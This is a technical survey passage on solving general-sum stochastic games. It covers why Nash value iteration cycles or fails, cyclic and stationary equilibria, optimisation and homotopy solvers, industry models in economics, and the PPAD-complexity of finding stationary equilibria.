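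Hu and Wellman's first convergence proof for their learning method (1998) relied on a lemma that the update is a contraction. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the lemma's proof, gave a counterexample, and provided stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds. Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida (2023), in *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games*, still find no easily identifiable contraction outside special cases such as zero-sum, symmetric and cooperative games. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) changes the equilibrium concept to obtain an iteration with a unique fixed point.

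### Selection rules do not remove the jumps

When a stage game has several equilibria, value iteration needs a rule for choosing one. *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (Kearns, Mansour and Singh, 2013) calls this rule a Nash selection function and proves that, in finite-horizon games, backward induction finds an equilibrium with any such rule. For infinite-horizon games, the paper reports a counterexample in which value iteration fails under every fixed rule. The current policies are not even approximately an equilibrium in infinitely many rounds of updating.

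A rule for choosing among equilibria makes the Nash operator single-valued but cannot make it continuous. In the Battle of the Sexes, the payoffs are (2, 1) if both players go north, (1, 2) if both go south and (0, 0) otherwise. In a version where each player also gets a bonus t for going north, the only equilibrium for t below −1 is for both to go south, and player 1 gets 1. For t above 1, the only equilibrium is for both to go north, and player 1 gets more than 3. For t between −1 and 1 there are three equilibria, in which player 2 gets 2, 1 + t and 2(1 + t)/3. These amounts are all different, so as t rises, player 2's payoff jumps if the rule switches away from both going south before t = 1. If the rule switches at t = 1, player 1's payoff jumps from 1 to 3.

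*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) explains that Shapley's iteration has no general-sum counterpart because the value of a general-sum game is not unique and is hard to compute at each step. This is only part of the explanation, because the restrain-or-take values jump even though the stage games on both sides of the jump have unique equilibria.

Players who use different rules to select an equilibrium can calculate values that no single equilibrium gives. Suppose two players repeat the Battle of the Sexes forever, without the bonus and with γ = 0.9. Player 1 always selects the equilibrium in which both go north, and calculates a value of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Player 2 always selects the one in which both go south, and also calculates 20. But the two rewards add up to at most 3 per step, so the players' values cannot add up to more than 30. If each player acts on the equilibrium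 they selected, player 1 goes north, player 2 goes south, and both get 0 at every step.

Medhin and colleagues point out that the Q-function changes with the rule for selecting equilibria, so players must agree on an equilibrium or have someone assign one. Even a shared rule may not be enough if players estimate the game separately. Kearns and colleagues also give an algorithm that estimates stage games from random samples, and they require both players to follow the same run of it. If each player ran such an algorithm separately on the restrain-or-take game, one might estimate a continuation value of 2.4 and take, while the other estimated 2.6 and restrained.

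### A game in which Q does not determine the policy

Zinkevich and colleagues found a more basic problem in a two-state game where only player 1 has a choice in state X and only player 2 has a choice in state Y. The player with the choice can either stay in the current state or move play to the other one. The discount factor is 3/4.

| State | Mover | Action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Next state |
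|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | player 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | X |
| X | player 1 | send | 0 | 3 | Y |
| Y | player 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | Y |
| Y | player 2 | send | 0 | 0 | X |

No pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium. For either mover, keeping forever is worth 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4.

- If player 2 keeps, player 1 prefers to send. Sending is worth (3/4) × 12 = 9, because player 1 then gets 3 at every step.
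- If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send, because alternating between the states is worth 36/7, about 5.14, from Y.
- If player 2 sends, player 1 prefers to keep, because sending leads to rewards of 0 forever.
- If player 1 keeps, player 2 prefers to keep, for the same reason.

All these preferences are strict, so if one player's policy is deterministic, the other's best reply is deterministic too. In a stationary equilibrium both players must therefore randomise, which they do only between actions with equal Q-values. Since keeping is one of player 1's best actions in X, V_1(X) = 1 + (3/4)V_1(X), so V_1(X) = 4. Sending must also be worth 4, so (3/4)V_1(Y) = 4 and V_1(Y) = 16/3. By the same reasoning, V_2(Y) = 4 and V_2(X) = 16/3. These values determine all the Q-values:

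| State and action | Q_1 | Q_2 |
|---|---|---|
| X, keep | 4 | 4 |
| X, send | 4 | 6 |
| Y, keep | 7 | 4 |
| Y, send | 3 | 4 |

Player 1's average in Y equals 16/3 only if player 2 sends with probability 5/12, since 7 × 7/12 + 3 × 5/12 = 16/3. Similarly, player 2's average in X equals 16/3 only if player 1 sends with probability 2/3. These probabilities form the game's only stationary equilibrium.

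The Q-values do not determine these probabilities. In the stage game at X, player 1 gets 4 from either action, so every mixture of the two is an equilibrium. The probability 2/3 makes player 2 indifferent in the other state. A single agent can break a tie between two actions in any way, but if player 1 breaks this tie differently, player 2 is no longer willing to randomise.

No calculation can recover the equilibrium policy from the Q-values alone, because games with different equilibria can have the same Q-values. *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) adds an amount b to player 1's reward when player 1 sends in X and when player 2 keeps in Y. For player 1 to be indifferent, b + (3/4)V_1(Y) must now equal 4, so V_1(Y) = (16 − 4b)/3. The changes in reward and continuation value cancel, so all eight Q-values stay the same. But the probability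 that player 2 sends becomes (5 + 4b)/12. With b = 1, this probability rises from 5/12 to 3/4, and V_1(Y) falls from 16/3 to 4. Every b between −1 and 7/4 gives such a game, so infinitely many games have identical Q-values and different equilibria.

In the game with b = 1, if player 2 sends with the wrong probability, 5/12, player 1 can get about 7.05 from X by always sending, compared with 4 for always keeping. If player 1 always sends, player 2 would always send too.

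Zinkevich and colleagues prove the general result for all games with two players, two states, deterministic transitions, one mover per state with at most two actions, and no deterministic stationary equilibrium. Each such game has a unique stationary equilibrium, and there is another game of the same type with the same equilibrium Q-values but a different equilibrium policy and different state values. Any rule that computes a policy from Q alone, including one that selects correlated equilibria, must return the same policy for both games, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

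The theorem does not exclude methods that use more information. With V_1(Y) as well as Q, one can find player 2's probability by solving one linear equation. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that storing both Q-values and state values might avoid the problem, though they knew of no algorithm that did so. *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (2019) later used one of these games to test learners that adjust their action probabilities according to accumulated regret. Two of them found the stationary equilibrium and two others did not.

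### What value iteration finds instead

Value iteration on the original game never settles when it starts from a guess of zero. In the first five rounds, the pairs of choices (player 1 in X, player 2 in Y) are keep-keep, send-keep, send-send, keep-send and keep-keep, and the same five pairs then repeat forever. Neither player ever faces a tie, so every selection rule gives the same sequence. If the players used any one of these pairs permanently, one of them could gain at least 1.14 by deviating.

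Together, however, the five pairs form an equilibrium. Value iteration computes the last decisions first, so the players go through the cycle in reverse order:

| Stage of the cycle | Player 1 in X | Player 2 in Y | Values in X (players 1, 2) | Values in Y (players 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | send | send | 6.82, 6.21 | 4.57, 4.71 |
| 2 | send | keep | 6.10, 6.28 | 9.10, 4.28 |
| 3 | keep | keep | 5.19, 2.62 | 8.13, 4.37 |
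| 4 | keep | keep | 5.59, 3.49 | 6.84, 4.49 |
| 5 | keep | send | 6.12, 4.66 | 5.12, 4.66 |

After stage 5, the players return to stage 1. At stage 3, player 1 gets 1 + (3/4) × 5.59 = 5.19 by keeping and (3/4) × 6.84 = 5.13 by sending. The same comparison favours the listed action at the other four stages. The player who moves gets more than 4 at every stage, whereas the stationary equilibrium gives the mover exactly 4.

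Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium, a finite sequence of stationary policies that the players repeat in a fixed order, such that no player gains by deviating at any stage. The players need a shared clock to know the current stage, but unlike players who punish deviations, they don't react to one another's past actions. As in the three-player continue-or-quit game, the values solve the recursion once the state includes the stage. The turn-taking in the restrain-or-take game is a cyclic equilibrium with two stages.

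Most of their results concern cyclic correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a referee draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately tells each player their part, and no player gains by disobeying. Their procedure runs value iteration for T rounds, finds the earlier round whose values are closest to the final ones, and returns the policies computed since then in reverse order. They prove the following for the rule that selects the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff:

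- In every game of the type above, and from every first guess, the values do not converge to those of the stationary equilibrium.
- In the same games, and again from every first guess, the procedure returns an exact cyclic correlated equilibrium after some finite number of rounds.

For other games, they give an approximate guarantee. If the values k rounds apart differ by at most ε, the k policies in between form a cyclic correlated equilibrium in which no player can gain more than εγ/(1−γ^k) by deviating. All values stay within a bounded range, so two rounds must eventually have nearly equal values, whatever the game or the rule. The guarantee does not limit how many rounds this takes or how long the cycle is, and they leave both questions open.

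Short cycles were common in their experiments, which used games with random integer rewards from 0 to 99, random deterministic transitions and γ = 0.75. In games with one mover per state, value iteration settled into a stationary policy or a cycle of at most 100 rounds in 99.99% of cases. Nearly half of the games in which it did not reach a stationary equilibrium had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the rest had one that it did not find. When both players moved simultaneously, with ten states and three actions each, in 26% of games none of the eight update rules they tried reached a stationary equilibrium. The rule that maximises total payoff found a cyclic correlated equilibrium in about 99% of the games.

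The discount factor of 0.75 probably helped to keep the cycles short. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2006) studies another game in which the players take turns, and the mover either quits, which ends the game, or passes the turn. Players 1 and 2 receive 1 and −2 if player 1 quits, and 2 and −1 if player 2 quits. The cyclic equilibrium has 4 stages for γ = 2/3, 8 for γ = 0.9 and 693,149 for γ = 0.999999. The length grows because player 1 will wait m steps for a payoff of 2 instead of taking 1 now as long as 2γ^m exceeds 1, which holds for m up to about 0.69/(1−γ).

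### Bounds on all equilibrium values

Even when value iteration doesn't converge, a set update like the one in Mertens and Parthasarathy's existence proof can help locate the equilibria. Let F(W) contain every value function whose entries are Nash payoffs of the stage games built from some member of W. Applying F repeatedly, starting from the set of all values that the rewards allow, gives a sequence of sets. A solution V of the Nash-Bellman equation is in every set, because its entries are Nash payoffs of its own stage games. After k rounds, any run of value iteration that starts in the first set is in the set produced by k applications of F, whichever selection rule it uses. The sets therefore bound all solutions and the values of every cycle.

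Garrido-Merchán describes the same construction for repeated games, where the set of equilibrium payoffs is the largest set that such an update reproduces. The definition specifies the largest because F can reproduce several sets. In the restrain-or-take game, F maps each of the sets {(1, 1)} and {(10, 10)} to itself.

Starting from all possible values in that game, the sets keep every symmetric value from 1 to 10, not just the three solutions, because each is the value of some equilibrium in which the policies change over time. For example, the value 7 results if both players restrain for four steps, then restrain with probability 0.559 for one step, and with probability 1/2 from then on. The last phase is worth 2.5, so just before it the players are indifferent and any mixture is an equilibrium. Restraining with probability 0.559 at that step gives a value of 2.676, and the four earlier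 steps of restraint raise this to 4.141, 5.313, 6.25 and 7. No player gains by deviating in those four steps, since the continuation value is always above 2.5. The bounds of 1 and 10 are therefore exact for equilibria in general, and only a restriction to stationary policies would leave just 1, 2.5 and 10.

A coarser update on sets of value functions is a contraction, although F is not. Li, Adjé and colleagues (2020), in *Bounding Fixed Points of Set-based Bellman Operator and Nash Equilibria*, consider one cost-minimising agent whose cost table may be any member of a known compact set. Their operator takes a set of value functions and returns the results of applying the single-agent Bellman update to each function with each possible cost table. For a fixed cost table, the Bellman update is a contraction with factor γ. The set operator is a contraction with the same factor if the distance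 between two sets is the largest distance from a point of either set to the nearest point of the other. It therefore has exactly one fixed set, and iteration converges to it from any starting set. If the cost table changes in every round, the agent's values may never converge, but they approach this set.

In their example, an agent in a single state has two actions, and γ = 0.9. The first action costs either 0 or 1, and the second never costs less than the first. If the cost of the first action stays fixed, the value is 0 or 10. If it varies from round to round, the value can move anywhere between 0 and 10, and the fixed set is this whole interval.

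To apply this to games, Li and colleagues assume that player 1 alone controls the transitions. The other player's policy then affects player 1's costs but not the transitions, so any set containing every cost player 1 could face at a Nash equilibrium gives a fixed set that contains player 1's value in every Nash equilibrium. The simplest cost set is the interval from the lowest to the highest possible cost of each action. The result does not cover games in which both players affect the transitions, such as restrain-or-take or the keep-or-send game.

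Two other iterations converge in any game and give looser bounds on a player's value in any equilibrium. The lower bound is the most a player can guarantee against the worst behaviour of the others, and Kearns and colleagues prove that the iteration computing it converges for general-sum games. The upper bound is the most a player could get if everyone cooperated, which is a single-agent problem over joint actions. In the keep-or-send game, player 1's equilibrium value in X lies between 4 and 9, and player 2's in Y lies between 4 and about 5.14.

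The policies that come with these bounds may not be equilibria. If both players in the keep-or-send game expect the best, both send, and player 1 gets 0 instead of the 9 it expected. If both expect the worst, both keep, and player 1 gets 4 but could get 9 by sending.

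## Solving the equation for a known game

Value iteration keeps only values, which may cycle and may not determine the policies. If the rewards and transition probabilities are known, one can instead search jointly for V and π that satisfy the Nash-Bellman equation.

### A minimisation problem whose minimum is zero

Filar, Schultz and colleagues (1991), in *Nonlinear programming and stationary equilibria in stochastic games*, turned this search into an optimisation problem. For each player and state, define the gap

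V_i(s) − Σ_a π_1(a_1|s) ⋯ π_n(a_n|s) Q_i(s,a),

with Q_i computed from V_i as before. The objective is the sum of the gaps over all players and states. The constraints require each π_i(·|s) to be a probability distribution and forbid any action from beating the value:

Σ_{a_-i} π_-i(a_-i|s) Q_i(s,a_i,a_-i) ≤ V_i(s) for every player i, state s and action a_i.

Under these constraints no gap is negative, because the sum in each gap is a weighted average of amounts that are at most V_i(s). At a stationary equilibrium every gap is zero. Conversely, if the objective is zero, every gap is zero, and zero gaps and the constraints together make up the Nash-Bellman equation. A stationary equilibrium exists by the Fink-Takahashi theorem, so the minimum is always zero, and only stationary equilibria attain it.

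If a point satisfies the constraints and has objective value c, no player can gain more than c/(1−γ) by deviating from π, because no deviation earns more than V_i and following π loses at most c per step relative to V_i.

Filar and colleagues wrote a similar program for average rewards, but a small objective value in it does not imply a near-equilibrium. For zero-sum games with average rewards, they also gave a program that finds the best stationary policies even if none are optimal. It minimises the difference between the most player 1 could get against π_2 and the least player 1 could get by playing π_1, summed over the states. In the Big Match, the minimum is 1/2. No stationary policy guarantees player 1 more than 0, but player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by playing Left and Right equally often.

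However, an algorithm can get stuck at a local minimum, where the objective is not zero but every small change raises it. This happens in the restrain-or-take game if γ is 0.4 instead of 0.8. Taking is then always better, because restraining is better only if the value of state A exceeds 5, and no player can get more than 3.75. The only equilibrium is therefore for both players to take, with value 1.

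If both players always restrain, the lowest values that satisfy the constraints are 3.75 each, which is what a player would get by always taking against such a partner. Restraining gives 2 + 0.4 × 3.75 = 3.5, so each gap is 0.25 and the objective is 0.5. If player 1 takes with probability 0.1, player 1's gap falls to 0.225, but player 2's rises to 0.317, and the objective increases to 0.542. If both players do so, the objective is 0.571. Mutual restraint is therefore a local minimum, and an algorithm that only accepts steps that lower the objective cannot leave it.

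For two-player zero-sum discounted games, every local minimum of the corresponding program is a global minimum, so simple descent is enough.

### Descent methods

Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2015), in *Two-Timescale Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tried to avoid the bad local minima by choosing a different downhill direction from the steepest one. Their algorithm OFF-SGSP uses the known rewards and transitions, and ON-SGSP estimates what it needs from play. Both update the values quickly, so that V stays close to the value of the current policies, and change the policies slowly. In each update, the probability of an action moves in whichever direction lowers the objective. The step is proportional to

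√π_i(a_i|s) × |payoff of a_i against π_-i, minus V_i(s)|.

The policies stop changing when each action either has probability zero or is worth V_i(s). All equilibria have this property, but so can policies that give probability zero to an action worth more than V_i(s). Prasad and colleagues argue that these non-equilibrium policies are unstable, so the algorithm moves away from them.

That argument fails in general. The proof considers only how an action changes the payoff of the player who takes it. But the objective sums the gaps of all players, so the direction of each step depends on how the action changes everyone's payoff. In the restrain-or-take game with γ = 0.4, suppose both players almost always restrain, so each player's value is about 3.33. Taking would raise player 1's payoff by 0.33 and lower player 2's by 2.67. The update therefore lowers the probability of taking, and the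 policies settle at mutual restraint, which is not an equilibrium.

ON-SGSP nevertheless outperformed Nash Q-learning, Hu and Wellman's learning method, in experiments. In a repeated game with three actions per player and γ = 0.8, ON-SGSP reached an equilibrium in all 100 runs, while Nash Q-learning oscillated or ended outside equilibrium in 95 of them. In the other test, two agents moved on a 30 × 30 grid, with rewards that fell as they moved apart. The game had 810,000 states, one for each pair of positions. ON-SGSP brought the agents together into a 4 × 4 area after about 20 million iterations, or 25 per state. Nash Q-learning reached only an 8 × 8 area after about 50 million, and its policies had not settled. Fifty million iterations took ON-SGSP about 42 minutes and Nash Q-learning nearly 50 hours, because Nash Q-learning solves a stage game in every iteration. OFF-SGSP, the version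 for a known game, was too slow for this grid.

Both agents on the grid receive the same reward, so an action that helps one helps the other equally. The large test therefore could not reveal the problem with the summed objective.

Natalia Akchurina had proposed a related method in 2009. It solves differential equations numerically, using the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory:

dπ_i(a_i|s)/dt = π_i(a_i|s) × (payoff of a_i against π_-i, minus V_i(s)).

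An action becomes more likely if it does better than the player's current average. Only the player's own payoff matters, so in the restrain-or-take game with γ = 0.4, taking becomes more likely from any mixture and the players reach the equilibrium. In other games the policies may not converge. In the zero-sum table with payoffs 2, −1, −1 and 1, for example, they circle the equilibrium forever. According to Prasad and colleagues, Akchurina showed convergence only empirically, on randomly generated games.

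### Minimising two errors from recorded play

The gap program needs constraints in every state, which is impractical if the states are too numerous to list. Pérolat and colleagues replace the constraints with a second error. For each player and state they measure two residuals:

- the best-reply residual, max_{a_i} Σ_{a_-i} π_-i(a_-i|s) Q_i(s,a_i,a_-i) − V_i(s)
- the evaluation residual, Σ_a π_1(a_1|s) ⋯ π_n(a_n|s) Q_i(s,a) − V_i(s)

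If both residuals are zero everywhere, V and π solve the Nash-Bellman equation. For mutual restraint with γ = 0.4, no V makes both zero. Setting V to 3.75 gives a best-reply residual of 0 and an evaluation residual of −0.25, and setting it to 3.33 gives 0.33 and 0.

Their guarantee concerns average gains from deviating instead of the largest gain in any state, because a finite sample says little about the worst state. Let F be the average over players of the two mean squared residuals added together. Then the root mean square of what players could gain by deviating is at most

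√(2C) / (1−γ) × √F.

The constant C is the largest ratio, over all policies and states, of how often the policies visit a state to the weight that state receives in the residuals. With γ = 0.9, C = 1 and √F = 0.01, the bound is about 0.14. If some policies lead to states that the data hardly cover, C is large and the bound is too loose to be informative.

The residuals can be estimated from recorded steps (s, a, r, s') by replacing the average over next states with V_i(s'). This is accurate if transitions are deterministic. Otherwise the squared error also includes variance from the random next state. Suppose a state gives no reward and leads with equal probability to states worth 0 and 10, with γ = 0.9. Its true value is 4.5, but each sampled target is 0 or 9, so the squared error is 20.25 even when V is exactly right. Minimising this error therefore favours predictable transitions over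 accurate values.

Pérolat and colleagues trained two neural networks per player, one for Q and one for the policy. They discarded the Q-networks after training, since Q does not determine the policy. The tests used random turn-based games with 100 states, five actions, deterministic transitions, γ = 0.9 and up to five players. Each player's reward was higher near a state chosen at random for that player. After training on 2,500 recorded steps, players could raise their total reward by at most 8% on average over the states. The networks overfitted with fewer samples, and results with random transitions were less conclusive.

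The sum of the residuals is not convex in V and π, so gradient descent on it is not guaranteed to reach zero either. These results show that gradient descent can work well in one family of games.

### Following a path from an easy game

Homotopy methods start from a game whose solution is easy to compute, change it gradually into the game of interest, and track the solution along the way. *Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Herings and Peeters, 2000) introduced the first such algorithm that converges for almost all finite discounted games.

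Their method begins with a prior, a guess about how each player behaves in each state. For a number t between 0 and 1, they define a modified game in which every player believes the others follow the prior with probability 1−t and their actual policies with probability t, independently at each step. At t = 0, each player faces a separate decision process, which almost always has a single optimal policy. At t = 1, the modified game is the original one. The equilibria for all values of t form curves, and one of them leads from the solution at t = 0 to an equilibrium of the original game.

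The restrain-or-take game with γ = 0.8 has simple curves. Restraining is the best reply if the partner restrains with probability above 1/2. Let the prior be that each player restrains with probability 0.6. If the partner actually restrains with probability q, a player in the modified game believes this probability is 0.6(1−t) + tq.

- Both restraining is an equilibrium for every t, since the belief is 0.6 + 0.4t. This curve runs from t = 0 to the solution with value 10.
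- Both taking is an equilibrium only if 0.6(1−t) is at most 1/2, so for t of at least 1/6. At t = 1 it gives the solution with value 1.
- Mixing with q = 0.6 − 0.1/t makes both players indifferent. This probability rises from 0 at t = 1/6 to 1/2 at t = 1, where the value is 2.5.

The last two curves meet at t = 1/6, so they form a single curve that links the solutions with values 1 and 2.5 and never reaches t = 0. With a prior of 0.4 instead, the path from t = 0 ends at the solution with value 1, and the other curve links the solutions with values 2.5 and 10. If the prior is exactly 1/2, both players are indifferent at t = 0 and the path has no definite start.

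In almost all games, the curves neither branch nor stop between t = 0 and t = 1. Exactly one solution at t = 1 therefore connects to the start at t = 0, and the rest connect to each other in pairs, so the number of stationary equilibria is odd. Because a curve can turn back, as the linking curve does at t = 1/6, an algorithm can't just raise t step by step and solve again. Instead, it measures progress by distance along the curve, repeatedly taking a short step along the tangent and then correcting the error.

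The prior determines which equilibrium the method finds. Harsanyi and Selten had used the same kind of path for one-shot games as part of a theory of which equilibrium rational players would select. A stochastic game allows several versions of this path, depending on whether a player's doubts about different opponents, or about different times, are linked. Herings and Peeters show in *Equilibrium Selection in Stochastic Games* that only one of the versions they considered agrees with that theory. Researchers can also search for several equilibria by varying the prior. In the first experiments, using five priors per game found 1.6 different equilibria on average.

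The original path has a kink wherever an action starts or stops being used, which slows the computation. Later methods add a multiple of the logarithms of each player's action probabilities to that player's payoff, and shrink this term to zero as the modified game approaches the original. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, every action keeps a positive probability until the end, and the path stays smooth. *An Interior-Point Path-Following Method to Compute Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Dang, Herings and Li, 2020) describes a method that can start from any policies that use every action. In five small examples, it took 18% to 35% as long as the older method. *The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure* (Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023) keeps the original method's prior. Both methods extend the guarantee from almost all finite discounted games to all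 of them.

sGameSolver's *A homotopy-based solver for stochastic games* describes free software that implements the logarithmic method and a logit version. In the logit version, players choose better actions more often but not always, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × payoff). At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows their behaviour approaches an equilibrium. The developers find the logit version more robust and recommend the logarithmic one for finding several equilibria. The solver can also start from a known equilibrium and follow its curve to the partner equilibrium, as sGameSolver's *Starting the solver at some equilibrium* explains.

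In the restrain-or-take game with γ = 0.8, the logit path is a straight line. At λ = 0 both players restrain with probability 1/2, which gives the value 2.5 and makes them indifferent between the two actions, so the same mixture remains a solution for every λ. The path therefore ends at the middle solution, which value iteration never reaches. This is a coincidence of the game's numbers, and almost any small change in the rewards would bend the path towards one of the other two solutions.

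The following average times come from different computers and different games, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Method | Players | States | Actions per player | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herings and Peeters | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.26 seconds |
| Dang and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 hours 40 minutes |
| Eibelshäuser and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 8 | 53 seconds |
| Eibelshäuser and colleagues | 2 | 800 | 2 | 49 minutes |
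| Eibelshäuser and colleagues | 5 | 200 | 2 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| sGameSolver, logit version (one game) | 2 | 64 | 4 | 15 seconds |

The number of players matters most, because five players with eight actions each have 32,768 joint actions in every state. In the tests by Eibelshäuser and colleagues, fewer than 1% of runs with the default settings failed at first.

The guarantee that the path reaches an equilibrium doesn't limit the path's length. The path is unlikely to be short in every game, because *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) proves that finding even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard in turn-based games.

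### Industry models in economics

Economists need Markov perfect equilibria for models in which firms invest, enter a market and leave it. Most of these models build on a framework that Ericson and Pakes published in 1995, in which the state lists each firm's characteristics, such as the quality of its product. Ten firms with 20 possible quality levels each give about 10 trillion states if the model distinguishes the firms by name.

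The standard algorithm, by Pakes and McGuire (1994), stores a value and a policy for every firm in every state and updates them without solving stage games. In each round, every firm computes its best reply to its rivals' policies from the previous round, using the old values for the future, and stores the reply and its payoff. If nothing changes from one round to the next, each policy is a best reply to the others and the values are correct, so the result solves the Nash-Bellman equation.

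But the policies and values may keep changing forever, because each player responds to the other's previous policy just as the other changes it. This happens in the restrain-or-take game with γ = 0.8 when the algorithm starts from values of 0 and policies of restraint. In the first round, both players take, expecting the other to restrain, and store the value 3. In the next round, each expects the other to take. Since 3 is above 2.5, each restrains and stores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Both then take again, and the values approach a cycle between 3.57 and 1.43.

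A common remedy is to move only part of the way to the new values in each round. Moving halfway in this example gives stored values of 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, which converge to the solution value of 1. This damping often works, but it is not guaranteed to, and it cannot show whether other equilibria exist. Researchers have computed several equilibria for some models in the Ericson-Pakes framework, which matters when they use a model to predict the effects of a policy.

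Two changes make larger models feasible. A later algorithm by Pakes and McGuire simulates the industry and updates only the states it visits, which may be a small fraction of all states. The other change is to let time run continuously, so that only one firm's state changes at any instant. If each of ten firms can move up, move down or stay in place, a discrete step has 3^10 = 59,049 possible outcomes, while in continuous time there are 20 possible next changes.

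Recent work either checks candidate solutions after computing them or restricts the model to make a guarantee possible. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025), a study of predatory pricing, takes the first approach. It trains pricing agents against one another with deep reinforcement learning, then tests whether the resulting strategies form an equilibrium.

Abbring, Campbell and Yang (2026), in *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly*, restrict the model to at most two firms, which decide only whether to enter and whether to stay, and whose technology improves at random and never gets worse. They prove that there is a symmetric equilibrium in which a firm never leaves while a rival with worse technology stays, and that all such equilibria give the same predictions about market conditions and the firms' technology.

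Their algorithm rests on an observation about two identical firms that each randomise between staying and leaving. Leaving is worth 0, so staying must also be worth 0. This makes it possible to compute some values without knowing how the game continues. Suppose both firms have the best technology, and let W(c) be a firm's value just after both have decided to stay, when the persistent market condition is c. If the cost κ of staying next period is below the value of staying together, both stay. Otherwise they either randomise or both leave, and in both cases each gets 0. So

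W(c) = γ E[ profit + max(0, W(c') − κ) ],

where E is the expected value over next period's conditions, including c'. This is the Bellman equation of a single firm that decides when to stop, and its right-hand side is a contraction.

With W known, the algorithm computes the values for the other combinations of technologies one group at a time, solving a contraction for each group. Abbring and colleagues call the method "Fake Backward Induction" because the order resembles backward induction, although the game has no last period and can return to earlier states. Computing one equilibrium of their example takes 10.2 seconds on one processor core. The guarantee does not extend to games with three or more firms, or to games in which firms choose how much to invest. For these, Abbring and colleagues suggest using the solution of the simpler game as the start of a homotopy path.

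## How hard the equation is to solve

The methods for solving a known game either fail in some cases or have no useful bound on their running time. One reason to expect this is that finding a stationary equilibrium of a general-sum game, and so a solution of the Nash-Bellman equation, is PPAD-complete, and PPAD-complete problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

### What PPAD-completeness means

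Every problem in PPAD has a guaranteed solution. The model problem is End of the Line, which Deng and colleagues define in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* on a directed graph whose vertices are all strings of n bits. Two circuits compute each vertex's successor and predecessor, so every vertex has at most one edge in and one edge out, and the graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated vertices. The string of n zeros starts a path that must stop somewhere, so a second endpoint exists. The task is to find any endpoint other than the first. With n = 100 there are about 10^30 vertices, and following the path one step at a time may require visiting a large share of them.

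A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for stationary equilibria would therefore give one for every problem in PPAD, including finding Nash equilibria of one-shot games. PPAD-completeness doesn't prove that no such algorithm exists. It also concerns the worst case, so a solver can still handle a particular 64-state game in 15 seconds. And it concerns finding some solution, which can be much easier than finding a specified one. Finding the end of the path that starts at the all-zeros string is PSPACE-complete, which is probably far harder, and deciding whether a stochastic game has an equilibrium in pure strategies is at least that hard.

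The result also makes NP-hardness unlikely. If finding an equilibrium were NP-hard, one could translate any logical formula into a game whose equilibria show whether some assignment satisfies the formula. For an unsatisfiable formula, an equilibrium would be a short proof that no assignment works. Complexity theorists doubt that all unsatisfiable formulas have short proofs, since that would mean NP = co-NP.

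### Exact solutions can be irrational

An algorithm can write an exact equilibrium as fractions only if the equilibrium probabilities are rational. In general-sum games they can be irrational, even when players take turns. For example, consider a game with γ = 1/2 in which three players move in a fixed cycle. The mover either passes, which gives everyone 0, or quits, which ends the game. A player who quits gets 1, the player who moved just before gets 4, and the third player gets 0.

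No player can have a pure policy in a stationary equilibrium. If player 1 always quits, player 3 prefers to pass, because this is worth 4/2 = 2 instead of 1. Player 2 would then get nothing by passing and so quits, but in that case player 1 does better by passing. If player 1 always passes, player 3 quits, player 2 therefore passes, and player 1 should quit. All three players must be indifferent, and the equations have only the symmetric solution, in which each passes with a probability x that satisfies

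1 = 2(1 − x) + x²/8.

The first term is the gain when the next player quits, and the second is the value of one's own next turn if both others pass. The solution is x = 8 − 2√14, about 0.517.

In *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, Hansen and Nie constructed a family of three-player games with rational data but no rational equilibrium. They also proved that with two players who take turns, rational data always allow a rational equilibrium, and that finding one exactly is in PPAD. The results differ because of ties. When player 1 is indifferent between two actions, player 1 can mix them to give player 2 any value between player 2's Q-values for those actions. With a third player, the same mixture has to give both other players the right values. With four players, computing an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given integer,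 for which no polynomial-time algorithm was known when they wrote.

The usual target is therefore an ε-approximate equilibrium, from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. An approximate equilibrium may be far from any exact one. In the restrain-or-take game with γ = 0.4, mutual restraint is an approximate equilibrium for ε = 0.42, but in the only exact equilibrium both players take.

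### No harder than a one-shot game

Solving the equation is PPAD-hard for games with simultaneous moves, because a stochastic game with one state and γ = 0 is a one-shot game, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is PPAD-complete. Whether many states and a long future make the problem harder was an open question until 2021, when Deng and colleagues showed that they don't. Their result holds for any number of players, any γ below 1 and an error of 1/L, where L is written in binary, so the error can be exponentially small in the length of the input.

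Their proof uses a continuous map on policies like the one in Farina's existence proof, whose fixed points are the stationary equilibria. If no probability changes by more than d, no output changes by more than

9nS²A²R d / (1−γ)²,

where S is the number of states, A the largest number of actions and R a bound on the rewards. For two players, ten states, four actions, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the factor is 2.88 million. Locating an approximate fixed point then takes a very fine grid, but each grid point still has a short description, and the search over the grid becomes an End of the Line problem.

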